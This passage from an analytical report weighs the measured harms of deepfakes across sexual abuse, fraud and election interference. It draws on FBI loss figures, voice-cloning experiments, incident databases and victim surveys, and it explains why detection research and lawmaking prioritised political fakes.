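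The frauds that Chesney and Citron and the London workshop described are a small part of the FBI's total. Businesses lost about $30 million to AI-linked email compromise, a category that covers voice clones but also emails written by chatbots. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI discusses these scams under voice cloning but does not make clear whether every case involved a voice clone. Together, these losses total about $35 million, or 0.2% of all reported losses. The theft from Arup alone was almost as large as a year of losses to AI-linked email compromise in the United States.

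Reported losses are also a poor measure of the harm from employment fraud. Some job applicants use altered voices, and possibly deepfakes, in online interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network rather than to collect money. The London workshop had foreseen a similar crime, in which criminals impersonate someone by phone to gain access to a secure system. Victims reported losing only $13 million to AI-linked employment fraud, but the cost of what an impostor does inside a network would mostly be counted under other categories, if at all.

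The FBI's new numbers are rough in other ways. Its breakdown by type of crime covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-linked complaints, and $799 million of the $893 million in losses. The report also gives two totals for AI-linked complaints involving cryptocurrency, 7,623 with losses of $659 million and 8,712 with losses of $742 million. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on the third digit of the figures.

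### Claims of billions, and of years of growth

Several headlines made the AI-linked losses look much larger. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the correct AI figure, $893 million, in its text, but the total in its headline covers all internet crime. Fortra, a cybersecurity company, likewise grouped AI and cryptocurrency scams together as costing Americans billions. Cryptocurrency complaints alone came to $11.4 billion. That sum already includes most of the AI-linked losses, so adding the rest raises it by only $150–235 million.

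The FBI's figures can't show growth in AI-linked fraud either. A note in its tables for victims over 60 says the FBI did not capture that category in 2023 or 2024. Losses to all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025, but those totals aren't limited to crimes that used AI. The first year-on-year comparison will be possible with the 2026 figures. Even then, part of any increase may come from victims becoming more likely to mention AI in their reports.

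SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible for all fraud in which criminals used AI at any point, including to write messages. It doesn't hold for deepfake fraud, because nobody knows how much of the $893 million involved a deepfake. Other countries' records won't settle the question. Maras points out in *AI crime*, an essay for the United Nations' crime research institute, that the true extent of AI crime is unknown because governments have no common definition of it and no standard way to record it.

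### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

Good experimental evidence supports the claim that victims cannot tell a cloned voice from a real one, at least in short recordings of strangers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each person. They ran two experiments, with about 300 listeners in each.

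In the first experiment, listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be synthetic. The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% of the time when one was a clone of that person's voice, and only 11% of the time when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

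In the second experiment, listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They identified 61% of the clones, where guessing would have given 50%. In an earlier experiment by Mai and colleagues, listeners caught 73% of synthetic clips, but that experiment used older, publicly available software and only one speaker in each of two languages. The drop could come from better cloning or from the different test.

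A phone scam differs from both experiments. The clips in Barrington and colleagues' study lasted five seconds on average, and listeners did somewhat better at spotting clones in longer ones. Nobody heard a voice they knew, so the 80% figure does not show that four out of five parents would mistake a clone for their child. Parents know their child's voice far better, but a parent who hears screaming over a bad line has less chance to listen carefully, and the researchers didn't test that either.

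The same study also gives a reason to doubt victims who say they heard a voice clone, because listeners wrongly classified 33% of the real voices as AI-generated. Suppose scammers make 1,000 calls and use a clone in 50 of them. If victims made errors at the same rates as the listeners, they would correctly report about 30 clones and wrongly report about 310 human voices as clones. Real victims may be slower to suspect AI than volunteers told to look for it, which would lower both numbers. But people's inability to tell cloned voices from real ones can inflate the count of AI fraud as well as reduce it. Which error is larger depends on how common clones are in scam calls, and nobody has measured that.

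### Deloitte's $40 billion

The best-known forecast of losses came from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. In 2024, it projected that Americans' yearly losses to fraud could grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027 as criminals use generative AI. Biometric Update reported that Deloitte's conservative scenario was about $22 billion. The publication's headline described the projection as losses from AI-powered fraud.

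That description is misleading because the $40 billion includes frauds that don't involve AI. Deloitte's analysts scored each of the 26 kinds of fraud in the FBI's data for its exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates for each. Their starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023. The $40 billion is about 45 times the $893 million, but the two numbers measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was too high.

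Deloitte's projection is best compared with the FBI's overall loss total, and it has been close so far. Its stated growth rate of 32% a year implies about $21.4 billion for 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Losses would now have to grow by about 38% a year to reach the projected $40 billion in 2027. They are already close to the $22 billion that the conservative scenario projected for that year.

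Deloitte's explanation for the growth has held up less well. Total losses rose by $8.4 billion from 2023 to 2025. Even if none of the 2023 losses were linked to AI, the $893 million in AI-linked losses would account for only about 11% of the rise, though the true share could be larger if victims often miss AI's role. Deloitte considered business email fraud especially vulnerable, and its "aggressive" scenario projected that AI-assisted email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027. Reported losses to all email compromise, with or without AI, were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach that projection.

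A later Deloitte projection uses yet another definition, covering authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. It starts from Federal Trade Commission data instead of the FBI's. Deloitte expects losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. The projection includes 20 of the commission's 48 fraud categories, so it can't confirm or contradict the $40 billion figure.

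About half of the actual rise since 2023 came from investment fraud, where reported losses grew by 89% in two years, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, the largest part of that category, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to talk to the victims. Chatbots could do much of that work, which would make the fraud cheaper to run even without faked faces or voices. Some gangs have probably begun to use them this way.

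## Is sexual abuse the largest harm on every measure?

Sexual abuse accounts for the most deepfakes and probably the most victims, but fraud has caused far larger recorded financial losses. Nobody has measured damage to institutions well enough to rank the three channels on it. The figures below come from different years and places, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Measure | Sexual abuse | Fraud | Election interference | Largest |
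|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | About 3 million sexualised images from Grok in 11 days, an unknown share of them showing real people | No count of cloned calls or scam videos | 35 attempts to deceive voters in WIRED's 2024 database | Sexual abuse |
| People harmed | 2.2% of adults in ten countries | 22,364 AI-linked complaints to the FBI in 2025 | No agreed definition of a victim | Probably sexual abuse |
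| Money lost | Almost unrecorded | $893 million in AI-linked losses reported to the FBI in 2025 | $187 million spent on AI adverts in 2026, which is not a loss | Fraud |
| Damage to institutions | Some women withdraw from study or public life; no count | No measurement | No result known to have changed; false claims of fakery win support in experiments | Unknown |

Sexual abuse leads most clearly in the number of fakes made, even if only a tenth of the Grok images showed real people. But a single political or fraudulent fake can reach many people, while many sexual fakes reach only a few classmates. The fake Biden call was one recording that reached thousands of phones. *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about online threats, describes a scam video of the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, that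 22% of Slovaks, about a million people, reportedly saw. A count of viewings might put fraud or politics first, but nobody has made one for all three channels.

Sexual abuse's lead in people harmed is less certain, because researchers measured each type of misuse differently. Surveys reach victims of sexual deepfakes who never told anyone, whereas the fraud figure includes only people who complained to the FBI. Among reported cases alone, fraud has more victims. NCMEC learned of about 275 child victims of AI-made CSAM in two years, though that count leaves out adults.

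The surveys also disagree with each other. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, cite estimates for adults from 1.8% to 14.1%. They also cite a survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 36.3% said someone had used AI to make sexual images of them, six times the rate Thorn found. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, found a rate of 8.0% among 16,693 adults in ten countries, but they asked about any digitally altered nude or sexual image, whether or not it was made with AI.

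Even the lowest of these figures, 1.8% of America's roughly 265 million adults, would mean about 950,000 new victims of sexual abuse a year if the abuse was spread evenly over five years. That is more than 40 times the number of AI-linked fraud complaints. Fraud would have as many victims only if about one fraud victim in 40 complained. That is possible, although not all of the complaints involved a deepfake.

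Fraud causes much larger recorded financial losses than sexual abuse, partly because hardly anyone records what sexual abuse costs its victims. Raza writes that the FBI has documented billions of dollars in losses to synthetic-media fraud, but that is too high, because the FBI's total for all AI-linked crime was $893 million. With 950,000 victims a year, sexual abuse would match that total if each victim lost about $940 on average, which is less than a week's pay for a typical full-time American worker.

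Election interference does not rank first on any of these three measures, although its rank depends on who counts as a victim. It has few victims if only the people depicted count, but it could have more victims than sexual abuse if every voter who saw a misleading fake counts.

### Why two accurate counts disagree

Recorded Future's analysts collected 82 video and audio deepfakes that appeared between July 2023 and July 2024. All impersonated prominent public figures, namely heads of state, elected officials, candidates and journalists. The most common apparent purpose was scams (26.8%), followed by false statements (25.6%) and electioneering (15.8%). Character assassination and non-consensual pornography made up 10.9% each.

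The 2019 census put pornography at 96%, about nine times Recorded Future's figure. Both figures can be accurate because the samples were chosen differently. Ajder and colleagues looked in particular places, mostly pornography websites, whereas Recorded Future started with a set of people and looked for any use of their likeness. Recorded Future's set left out private individuals and entertainers, who dominated the census. The census left out audio, which made up 17% of Recorded Future's collection.

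Even within the census, who appeared depended on the kind of website. In the YouTube videos, 61% of the people were men, so the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) can't be right that 81% of the deepfake abuse on YouTube targeted female entertainers. The 81% is presumably the share for entertainers of both sexes.

The result depends on how cases are categorized as well as how they are found. All nine pornographic deepfakes in Recorded Future's collection showed women in politics. The three plainly political categories make up 52% of the collection, but an analyst who counted the pornography as an attack on those women's careers could put the political share at 63%.

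An invented example shows how much the sampling frame can affect the results. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes in a year, of which 600 are sexual, 300 are scam calls and 100 are political. One researcher searches the public web. She finds half of the sexual fakes, because the rest stay in private chats, 80% of the political ones, because their makers want an audience, and only 1% of the scam calls, because few victims record and post them. Another researcher collects only fakes of politicians, and finds 80% of the political fakes, 5% of the scam calls and 1% of the sexual fakes.

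| Kind of fake | True number | True share | Found on the web | Share reported | Found among fakes of politicians | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 600 | 60% | 300 | 78% | 6 | 6% |
| Scam calls | 300 | 30% | 3 | under 1% | 15 | 15% |
| Political | 100 | 10% | 80 | 21% | 80 | 79% |

One researcher reports that deepfakes are overwhelmingly sexual and the other that they are overwhelmingly political, though neither has misclassified anything. The web search correctly ranks sexual abuse first, but it makes fraud look negligible even though fraud is half as common as sexual abuse.

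The web search also misses most of the growth in fraud. If scammers double their calls to 600 the next year, fraud and sexual abuse each make up 46% of all fakes. But the researcher finds only six of those calls, up from three, and still reports that 78% of fakes are sexual.

An analyst who knew her detection rates could correct her counts by dividing by them, so three calls found at a rate of 1% would imply 300 calls made. But nobody knows the rate for scam calls, and with so few found, chance could change the estimate a lot. Even at a known rate of 1%, finding one call would give an estimate of 100, and finding five would give 500. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) advise analysts to give no estimate when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100. The worldwide number of cloned-voice calls may well be that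 uncertain.

### What the incident databases add

Fraud was the most common type of deepfake incident for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The database covers every kind of AI harm, so it doesn't depend on searching pornography sites. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews analyzed the database's 346 incidents for that year and found that 179 involved deepfakes. Of those, 107 (60%) were frauds.

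The pattern continued in 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), Daniel Atherton, who compiles the database's regular summaries, described impersonation for profit as the largest thread among entries added from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton published counts by category for the next six months, though the categories cover somewhat more than deepfakes.

| Entries added in 2026 | Scams | Political | Sexual abuse |
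|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| May to July | 27 | 25 | 12 |

One entry can cover one victim or thousands, so these counts don't show that fraud is more common than sexual abuse. A single entry in the database covers sexual images of at least 400 minors, reportedly made and sold at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, and another covers all the images that Grok made in its replies on X. A third covers a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam. Fraud entries can also cover many victims, as with the deepfake adverts that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor.

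The editor's choices also affect the counts. After seeing reports of AI-made media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the country's news for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Without them, the political category would have 11 entries, one fewer than sexual abuse. Atherton warns readers not to treat the groupings as measures of frequency.

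Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well the database tracks real events in driverless car testing, where California requires companies to report every collision. They compared those reports with the phases of high and low risk they had inferred from the database. The agreement score was 0.062, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. Deepfakes have no official record, so nobody can run the same test on them, but there is little reason to expect a better result.

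People still read the database as a measurement. In a February 2026 summary, Atherton called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues point out that a Guardian headline four days later credited a "study" with finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale.

### How badly are victims hurt?

Victim counts don't measure how badly each person was harmed, and Umbach and colleagues found that this varied widely. They asked people who had suffered any image-based sexual abuse, with real or altered pictures, about their most significant experience. Of these, 61.4% reported at least one harm, and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Others dismissed it, including an Australian man who described it as army friends having a laugh.

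Accounting for severity also changes who appears most affected. 9.4% of men and 6.6% of women said that someone had made an altered sexual image of them, although counts of the images themselves find almost only women and girls. But among people who had suffered any image-based abuse, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. If the same ratio holds for altered images, about 1.2 women suffered that harm for every man who did.

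Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims of sexual deepfakes and 10 people who had made such images. Victims described anxiety, depression, heavy drinking and trouble in their families, much as victims of leaked real pictures do. They also described having to prove that the pictures weren't real, a burden specific to fakes. One woman's abuser had put fake images on a subscription page in her name. She told her manager, who had been following the page and thought it was her side business, that it was fake. Viewers often know that a sexual deepfake is fake, but these victims suffered more because some viewers didn't. The 15 victim interviews illustrate the harm but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

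In some places the victim's family and community add to the harm. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student whose peers spread faked sexual images of her. She came under pressure to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to quit her studies. She didn't go to the police because she feared publicity and retaliation.

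Evidence about children is thinner. *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem* reports that children often suffer lasting shame, depression, post-traumatic stress and self-harm when offenders photograph their abuse and share the images online. It suggests that children who are recognisable in AI-made material may suffer in the same way. Researchers don't yet know whether the trauma differs between the two, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). That paper cites a survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults said that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict, but the survey measured opinions.

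Fraud can also ruin a person. AI-linked complaints to the FBI averaged about $40,000 each, and in one of Atherton's entries, a British widow reportedly lost $600,000 in a romance scam that used deepfakes of the actor Jason Momoa. Ranking fraud and sexual abuse by severity would require deciding how much lost money is as bad as a year of anxiety, and reasonable people will disagree.

### Harm that leaves nothing to count

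A threat can hurt someone even if no picture exists. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, 14.5% of adults said someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them, and 12.3% said someone had shared one. Those figures include real pictures, but a person who can fake an image can threaten anybody. One woman interviewed by Flynn and colleagues said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". Counts based on hotline reports and web searches miss threats that were never carried out.

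They also miss most of what people send privately. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, which appears to draw on the same Australian interviews, reports that perpetrators most often sent the images by direct message or in private chat groups. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told no one.

Some harm to politics goes unrecorded for a similar reason. Recorded Future thinks pornographic deepfakes probably deter women from running for office, but a woman who decides not to run leaves no incident to count. Its only example of a withdrawal is a man, Muharrem İnce, who left the Turkish presidential race in May 2023 after an alleged sex tape was released. İnce said the tape was probably a deepfake, and polls had him below 2%, so the case is weak evidence that a fake changed an election.

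Trust can be damaged even when nothing has been faked. After Britain's 2024 general election, some people decided that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate, was AI-generated, and he had to state publicly that he was real. In March 2026, amid rumours about the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, Grok reportedly labelled a genuine video of him as a deepfake. A count of deepfakes would include neither case. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-made items are only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, which suggests that deepfakes explain little of the deception there. But that figure also leaves out genuine recordings that people wrongly dismiss.

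## Why did early warnings about sexual abuse not set the agenda?

Reporters covering the Reddit forum and lawyers who worked with victims of domestic violence described sexual deepfakes before anyone had counted them. Platforms and some state lawmakers soon acted against the abuse. But the researchers who build detection software mostly worked on other problems, and the expert panels that ranked future threats left sexual deepfakes out. Raza and others have offered several explanations for this, but few have been tested.

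### Warnings from 2017 to 2020

The first warning was Samantha Cole's *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here*, published in VICE on 11 December 2017, which described a pornographic video with the face of the actress Gal Gadot. Cole wrote that almost anyone would soon be able to fake convincing footage of other people's words and actions, including sex. The article warned about both the abuse of women and the threat to truth in general, and later writers could take up either. On 26 January 2018, Cole reported that people were faking pornography of their friends and classmates. Four days later, Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news and the internet isn't ready* presented the same kind of video as the next threat to Facebook's efforts against fake news.

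The clearest early forecast of the sexual abuse came from two Californian lawyers, Adam Dodge of the domestic violence shelter Laura's House and Erica Johnstone, co-founder of a non-profit for victims of digital abuse. The non-profit announced their advisory, *Using Fake Video Technology To Perpetuate Intimate Partner Abuse*, on 25 April 2018 in *A new advisory helps domestic violence survivors prevent and stop deepfake abuse*. They reasoned that when many people use a technology with both good and bad uses, some abusive partners will use it too. The Reddit forum had reached 100,000 users before it closed, and people in such groups were already discussing blackmail and asking how to fake videos of former girlfriends. Dodge and Johnstone saw "every indication that it will become a problem".

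Most of the advisory explained what victims could do. California family courts can issue a restraining order against someone who destroys a partner's "mental or emotional calm", and judges had already applied this to people who disclosed a partner's private messages. Dodge and Johnstone argued that distributing a fake intimate image counts as abuse if exposing a real one does. They expected victims of believable fakes to lose jobs and relationships, as victims of leaked real pictures did.

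The forecast has no date or number, so nobody can score it, but it correctly described the abusers, their victims and their motives. Its practical advice is less useful now because the authors assumed that an abuser needed at least a few hundred photographs. They told people at risk to make their accounts private and ask friends to take pictures down, but an abuser can now get round most of those precautions with software that alters a single photograph.

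Other warnings followed within the year. *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Dodge trained detectives and sheriff's deputies in late 2018. It also described a woman in her 40s with no public profile. Someone had sent 491 photographs of her to a deepfake forum and offered to pay for a video, which members delivered two days later.

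The case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, reached the most people. In April 2018, less than a day after she criticised religious leaders on the BBC and Al Jazeera, abusers began spreading a faked sex video of her, along with her home address. Ayyub told the Post that police refused to file a report and smiled as they watched the video. The campaigner Noelle Martin described a similar pattern to The Next Web (2018). Harassers had circulated doctored sexual pictures of her since about 2012, years before deepfakes, and the abuse grew worse when she spoke about it in public.

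Sophie Maddocks's 2020 paper *'A Deepfake Porn Plot Intended to Silence Me'* takes its title from an essay by Ayyub. In it, Maddocks used material from Twitter and found that pornographic and political deepfakes silence critical speech in similar ways. The video of Ayyub was both sexual and political, since its makers were attacking a journalist for what she had said. A threat assessment that separates political fakes from pornography will usually count her case only as pornography.

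Maddocks also remarked that most deepfakes were pornographic while public attention centred on politicians. Joseph Cox had made the same comparison in VICE in October 2019, when he reported on the Deeptrace census. By 2020, people had identified the harm, roughly counted it and pointed out that attention was focused elsewhere.

### What Raza counted

Raza measured most directly where researchers' effort went. The 40 keyword searches of OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, included some specifically for work on NCII and returned 13,159 records. Raza removed off-topic papers, duplicates, papers in predatory journals and older papers with few citations, leaving 3,124 from 2017 to 2025. Of these, 438 had appeared at major venues for machine learning, computer vision, signal processing and multimedia, or were preprints with at least five citations.

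A program then scored the 438 papers on weighted keywords in their titles and abstracts and put each paper in its highest-scoring category. It put 49 papers, such as surveys and work on watermarks, in none of the threat categories. Raza used the same scheme to sort 13 widely cited benchmarks, which are shared datasets with standard scoring that let researchers compare their detectors.

| What the detector is for | Papers | Benchmarks |
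|---|---|---|
| Video of public figures | 276 (71.0%) | 10 |
| Synthetic voices | 111 (28.5%) | 3 |
| NCII made by the victim's peers | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes spread through private messages | 1 | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0 |

The choice of venues limits what the table shows. Raza acknowledges that the searches found little at conferences on computer security, AI ethics and how people use computers, where researchers are more likely to present work on victims' needs or platform policy. Interviews with victims would not appear in a count of detection papers. The single paper on peer-made NCII shows what researchers who build detectors were doing, but little about the work of criminologists or lawyers.

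Nobody checked the program's labels against a sample that a person had sorted. Raza offers two safeguards instead. When a paper scored equally in two categories, the program chose the more neglected one, which works against Raza's argument but affects only exact ties. Raza also considered what would happen if every label the program was unsure of had wrongly favoured the public-figure category, and estimates that the category's share would then be about half. It should be about 62%, because the program was unsure of 7.8% of the 438 papers, or about 34, and removing 34 from the category's 276 leaves 62% of the 389. The share falls to about half only if the 36 or so papers that matched no keyword are also removed, and those were never in the category. The result is therefore more robust to this kind of error than Raza suggests.

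The label "public figures" is a bigger problem. Raza's definition of the category also covers actors, and it treats any paper that mainly used one of nine standard face datasets as a clear example. Raza's list describes only two of the ten benchmarks in this category as showing public figures or celebrities. Three show actors, and the list describes the other five in terms such as "multi-face" or "in-the-wild". It would be more accurate to say that ten of the 13 benchmarks consist of faked faces. Someone who tests a detector on videos of paid actors may want to catch any face swap, not election deepfakes in particular.

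Such a detector might also recognise a faked video of a private woman. Raza searched the corpus for papers that trained a detector on the standard face datasets and then formally tested it on intimate images, live calls or privately shared fakes, and found none. Detectors also lose much of their accuracy when researchers move them from one face dataset to another, so it would be surprising if they worked on a very different kind of picture. The count is therefore strong evidence that detection researchers at these venues neglected peer-made NCII, but weaker evidence that they were preparing for faked politicians.

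### Why detection researchers looked elsewhere

Raza's first explanation is that researchers inherited their benchmarks. Reviewers can easily judge a paper that uses a familiar dataset because they can compare its results with earlier ones. A graduate student who builds a new kind of dataset must spend months on it and then defend every choice. The early benchmarks contained faked faces, so researchers kept studying those.

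The papers on voices fit this account. Almost all of them follow the approach of ASVspoof, a long-running challenge in which researchers compete to detect spoofed speech, so papers seem to have accumulated where a benchmark existed. But the causation may run the other way, since people build benchmarks for subjects they already care about. The match between face papers and face benchmarks is even weaker evidence, because Raza defined the category of the papers partly by the benchmarks they used, so the two counts were bound to agree. Raza did not run a proper test, which would follow what happened after someone released a benchmark for a neglected problem, or ask reviewers to judge similar papers that used familiar and unfamiliar data.

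The second explanation, that researchers cannot share the data, is better supported. Publishing a collection of intimate images would harm the people in them again, and Raza notes that researchers cannot collect AI-made CSAM at all. Machine-learning researchers normally publish a dataset and invite others to beat their score, so being unable to share data could by itself keep most of them from working on the problem.

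Researchers can partly get around this obstacle. Raza suggests testing detectors on pictures of consenting adults, or sending a detector to an organisation that already holds the illegal material and getting back only the scores. Nobody knows how many researchers considered such arrangements and gave up, or how many never thought about the problem. The explanation also applies only to people who need data. The delegates at the London workshop did not need any, and they left faked sexual images off their list as well.

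### News, money and panels

Raza also argues that researchers and funders take their priorities from the news, and that a faked video of a head of state gets far more coverage than a faked picture of a schoolgirl. Raza does not count stories per incident, so both the difference in coverage and its effect on researchers remain assertions.

Karin Wahl-Jorgensen and Matt Carlson (2021), in *Conjecturing fearful futures*, read 387 English-language news stories about deepfakes from January 2018 to the start of July 2019, more than half of them American. The first stories were about the Reddit forum and its pornography. Coverage "swiftly turned to political consequences" after the film director Jordan Peele and BuzzFeed released a deepfake of Barack Obama as a warning. Coverage returned to sexual images in late June 2019, when the app that produced fake nudes came out.

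In between, journalists had almost no political abuse to report, so they described what might happen. One British newspaper asked readers to imagine a fake recording of Donald Trump authorising a nuclear strike. Several outlets made their own deepfakes to show the danger. Political deepfakes received wide coverage with hardly any incidents, while the women on the forums were real victims whom reporters could have interviewed, so Raza's idea of coverage per incident doesn't describe this well.

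Even so, reporters did cover the abuse. Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson found concerns about pornography in many stories throughout the period, but they focused on what deepfakes meant for journalism and public life and did not measure how much of the coverage was about pornography. Gosse and Burkell (2020) identified four problems in news articles, including non-consensual sexual content. In *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*, Yadlin-Segal and Oppenheim (2021) found that abuse and harassment of women was among the main themes in coverage around the world. Mahr cites these last two studies as evidence that journalists often put deception ahead of abuse. All three studies relied on close reading, which can identify themes but is a poor way to measure how much space each one received.

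There is less evidence about funding. Raza writes that calls for funding follow the threat in the headlines, but gives no figures for grants. Security institutions took an interest, since the House Intelligence Committee held the hearing of June 2019 and a NATO centre published Hwang's forecast, but it is unknown whether they changed what detection researchers worked on. The acknowledgements in Raza's 276 papers could show this, since researchers normally thank their funders there.

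Some critics blame the choice of experts. Milena Popova, in *Reading out of context*, notes that early scholarship on deepfakes came from AI research, law and political science, and was concerned with fake news. Data & Society's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, published in September 2019, warned that if a few experts gained the power to decide what counts as true, women, people of colour and LGBTQ people would be more exposed to harm. Reporters relied heavily on computer scientists, above all Hany Farid, and Wahl-Jorgensen and Carlson suggest that academics can raise their profiles by describing a frightening future. But Farid also spoke to the Post for its article on pornographic fakes, and told technology companies to take the misuse of their tools more seriously, so the same expert could comment on fake news or pornographic fakes, depending on what reporters asked.

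The advisory by Dodge and Johnstone is the best evidence that the choice of experts mattered. They dealt with abusive partners in their work, and within five months of Cole's first article they had foreseen how such partners would use the software. But hindsight makes this example look stronger than it is, because people now look up the advocates who were right and forget any who raised false alarms. Expertise in abuse also wasn't strictly necessary, since the scholars Chesney and Citron reached similar conclusions in a paper mostly about politics and security, although Citron had studied online abuse for years.

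An advocate's testimony at the June 2019 House hearing was not enough to make sexual abuse the members' first concern. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, described "nightmarish scenarios" in which a foreign state faked a video of a candidate taking a bribe or a hacker claimed to have a recording of two world leaders, according to The World (2019). Stanford CIS's *Tackling the 'Deep Fake,' House Grasps for Solution to Doctored Videos* recounts that Citron told the same committee about Ayyub, who had gone offline for several months and could not work. The World's report also covered Ayyub.

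### Is abuse of women treated as a private matter?

Some feminist scholars give a more general reason. Burkell and Gosse's *Nothing new here* (2019) places deepfakes in an online culture that already devalued women and used their bodies against them. Mahr finds that even early researchers who acknowledged pornographic deepfakes rarely asked who the targets were or why. On this view, officials and experts treat a sexual fake as a private matter between a woman and the man who made it, but treat a faked speech as a public problem.

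Two facts are consistent with the explanation that attitudes to women led people to discount the warnings. The police officers turned Ayyub away, and the London workshop gave AI-assisted stalking a low score for harm because each offence concerns a single person. But the organisers' reasoning can explain that score without any attitude to women, since a crime against individual men would have scored low for the same reason. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking panels to rank crimes that differ only in whether the victims are mostly women and whether the harm is sexual or financial. Nobody appears to have done so with deepfakes.

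The response from technology companies fits this explanation less well, because they plainly saw the abuse as their concern. Reddit and Pornhub banned the videos within about two months of Cole's first article, and in September 2018 Google began letting victims request the removal of faked sexual images from its search results. The bans didn't stop the abuse, as new forums quickly replaced the old ones.

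A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that the early warnings gave machine-learning laboratories little to build. Dodge and Johnstone wanted restraining orders and Citron wanted a stronger criminal law, and neither remedy required better detection software. Their warnings were useful to judges, platforms and legislators, whereas the fear of a convincing fake speech gave laboratories the obvious technical task of detecting one. Like most of the other explanations, this one fits the evidence but remains untested.

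### What lawmakers did first

American lawmakers had different priorities from detection researchers. In July 2019, Virginia extended its law against sharing intimate images to cover faked ones. From that September, Texas banned deceptive political deepfakes shortly before elections. In October, California's governor signed one law that let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and another that restricted deceptive media about candidates in the 60 days before a vote. Within about four months, these three states had passed two laws on sexual deepfakes and two on political ones. Raza's corpus has 276 papers on one of these subjects and one paper on the other.

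California's legislators kept the two subjects together. PBS reported in 2024 that they had advanced further measures to outlaw deepfakes involving elections or pornography.

Federal law addressed sexual deepfakes before deepfakes in campaign adverts. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) discusses, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including faked ones, which it calls "digital forgeries". It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. In August 2023, the Federal Election Commission began a process that might have led to rules for AI deepfakes in campaign adverts, as PBS reported at the time, but campaigns in the 2026 midterms still faced no federal requirement to label them.

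The order in which laws passed is an imperfect guide to what lawmakers cared about most, because some laws are easier to pass than others. States already had laws against sharing real intimate pictures, and legislators could extend those to fakes by changing a few words. A law against faked political speech has to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. In 2018 and 2019, though, some legal experts thought the First Amendment might protect pornographic deepfakes too.

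Congress was also slow. Citron called for a comprehensive criminal law in late 2018, but President Trump did not sign the federal act until May 2025. Around that time, Cole wrote in 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* that people had "finally started to realize" that sexual abuse had always been the technology's main use.

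## Why did sexual misuse spread faster than political misuse?

People faking a politician's speech and people faking a nude picture of a colleague could use much of the same software. Yet surveys have found sexual fakes of private people in large numbers, while reviewers of the 2024 elections found only a few dozen attempts to deceive voters with AI. What each group stood to gain, and what it could already do without AI, explains this gap better than the software alone.

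### A simple model of misuse

Kshetri treated the making of abusive deepfakes as a trade-off. Investment, lost opportunities and psychological strain were the costs, and money and psychological satisfaction were the benefits. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), a study of what was then the largest forum for sexual deepfakes, draws on this account to interpret how the forum's members behaved. A simpler version needs four quantities:

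- the expected gain, which is what the misuser gets if the misuse works, multiplied by the chance that it works;
- the cost in money, time and skill;
- the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the punishment;
- the alternative, which is what the misuser would net from the best option that doesn't use AI.

The misuser's net gain is

net gain = expected gain − cost − expected penalty

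A person misuses AI when the net gain is positive and larger than the net gain from the alternative. The difference between the two gains is the uplift. A tool can make a harmful act worthwhile and still change nothing if misusers already had a better way to get what they wanted.

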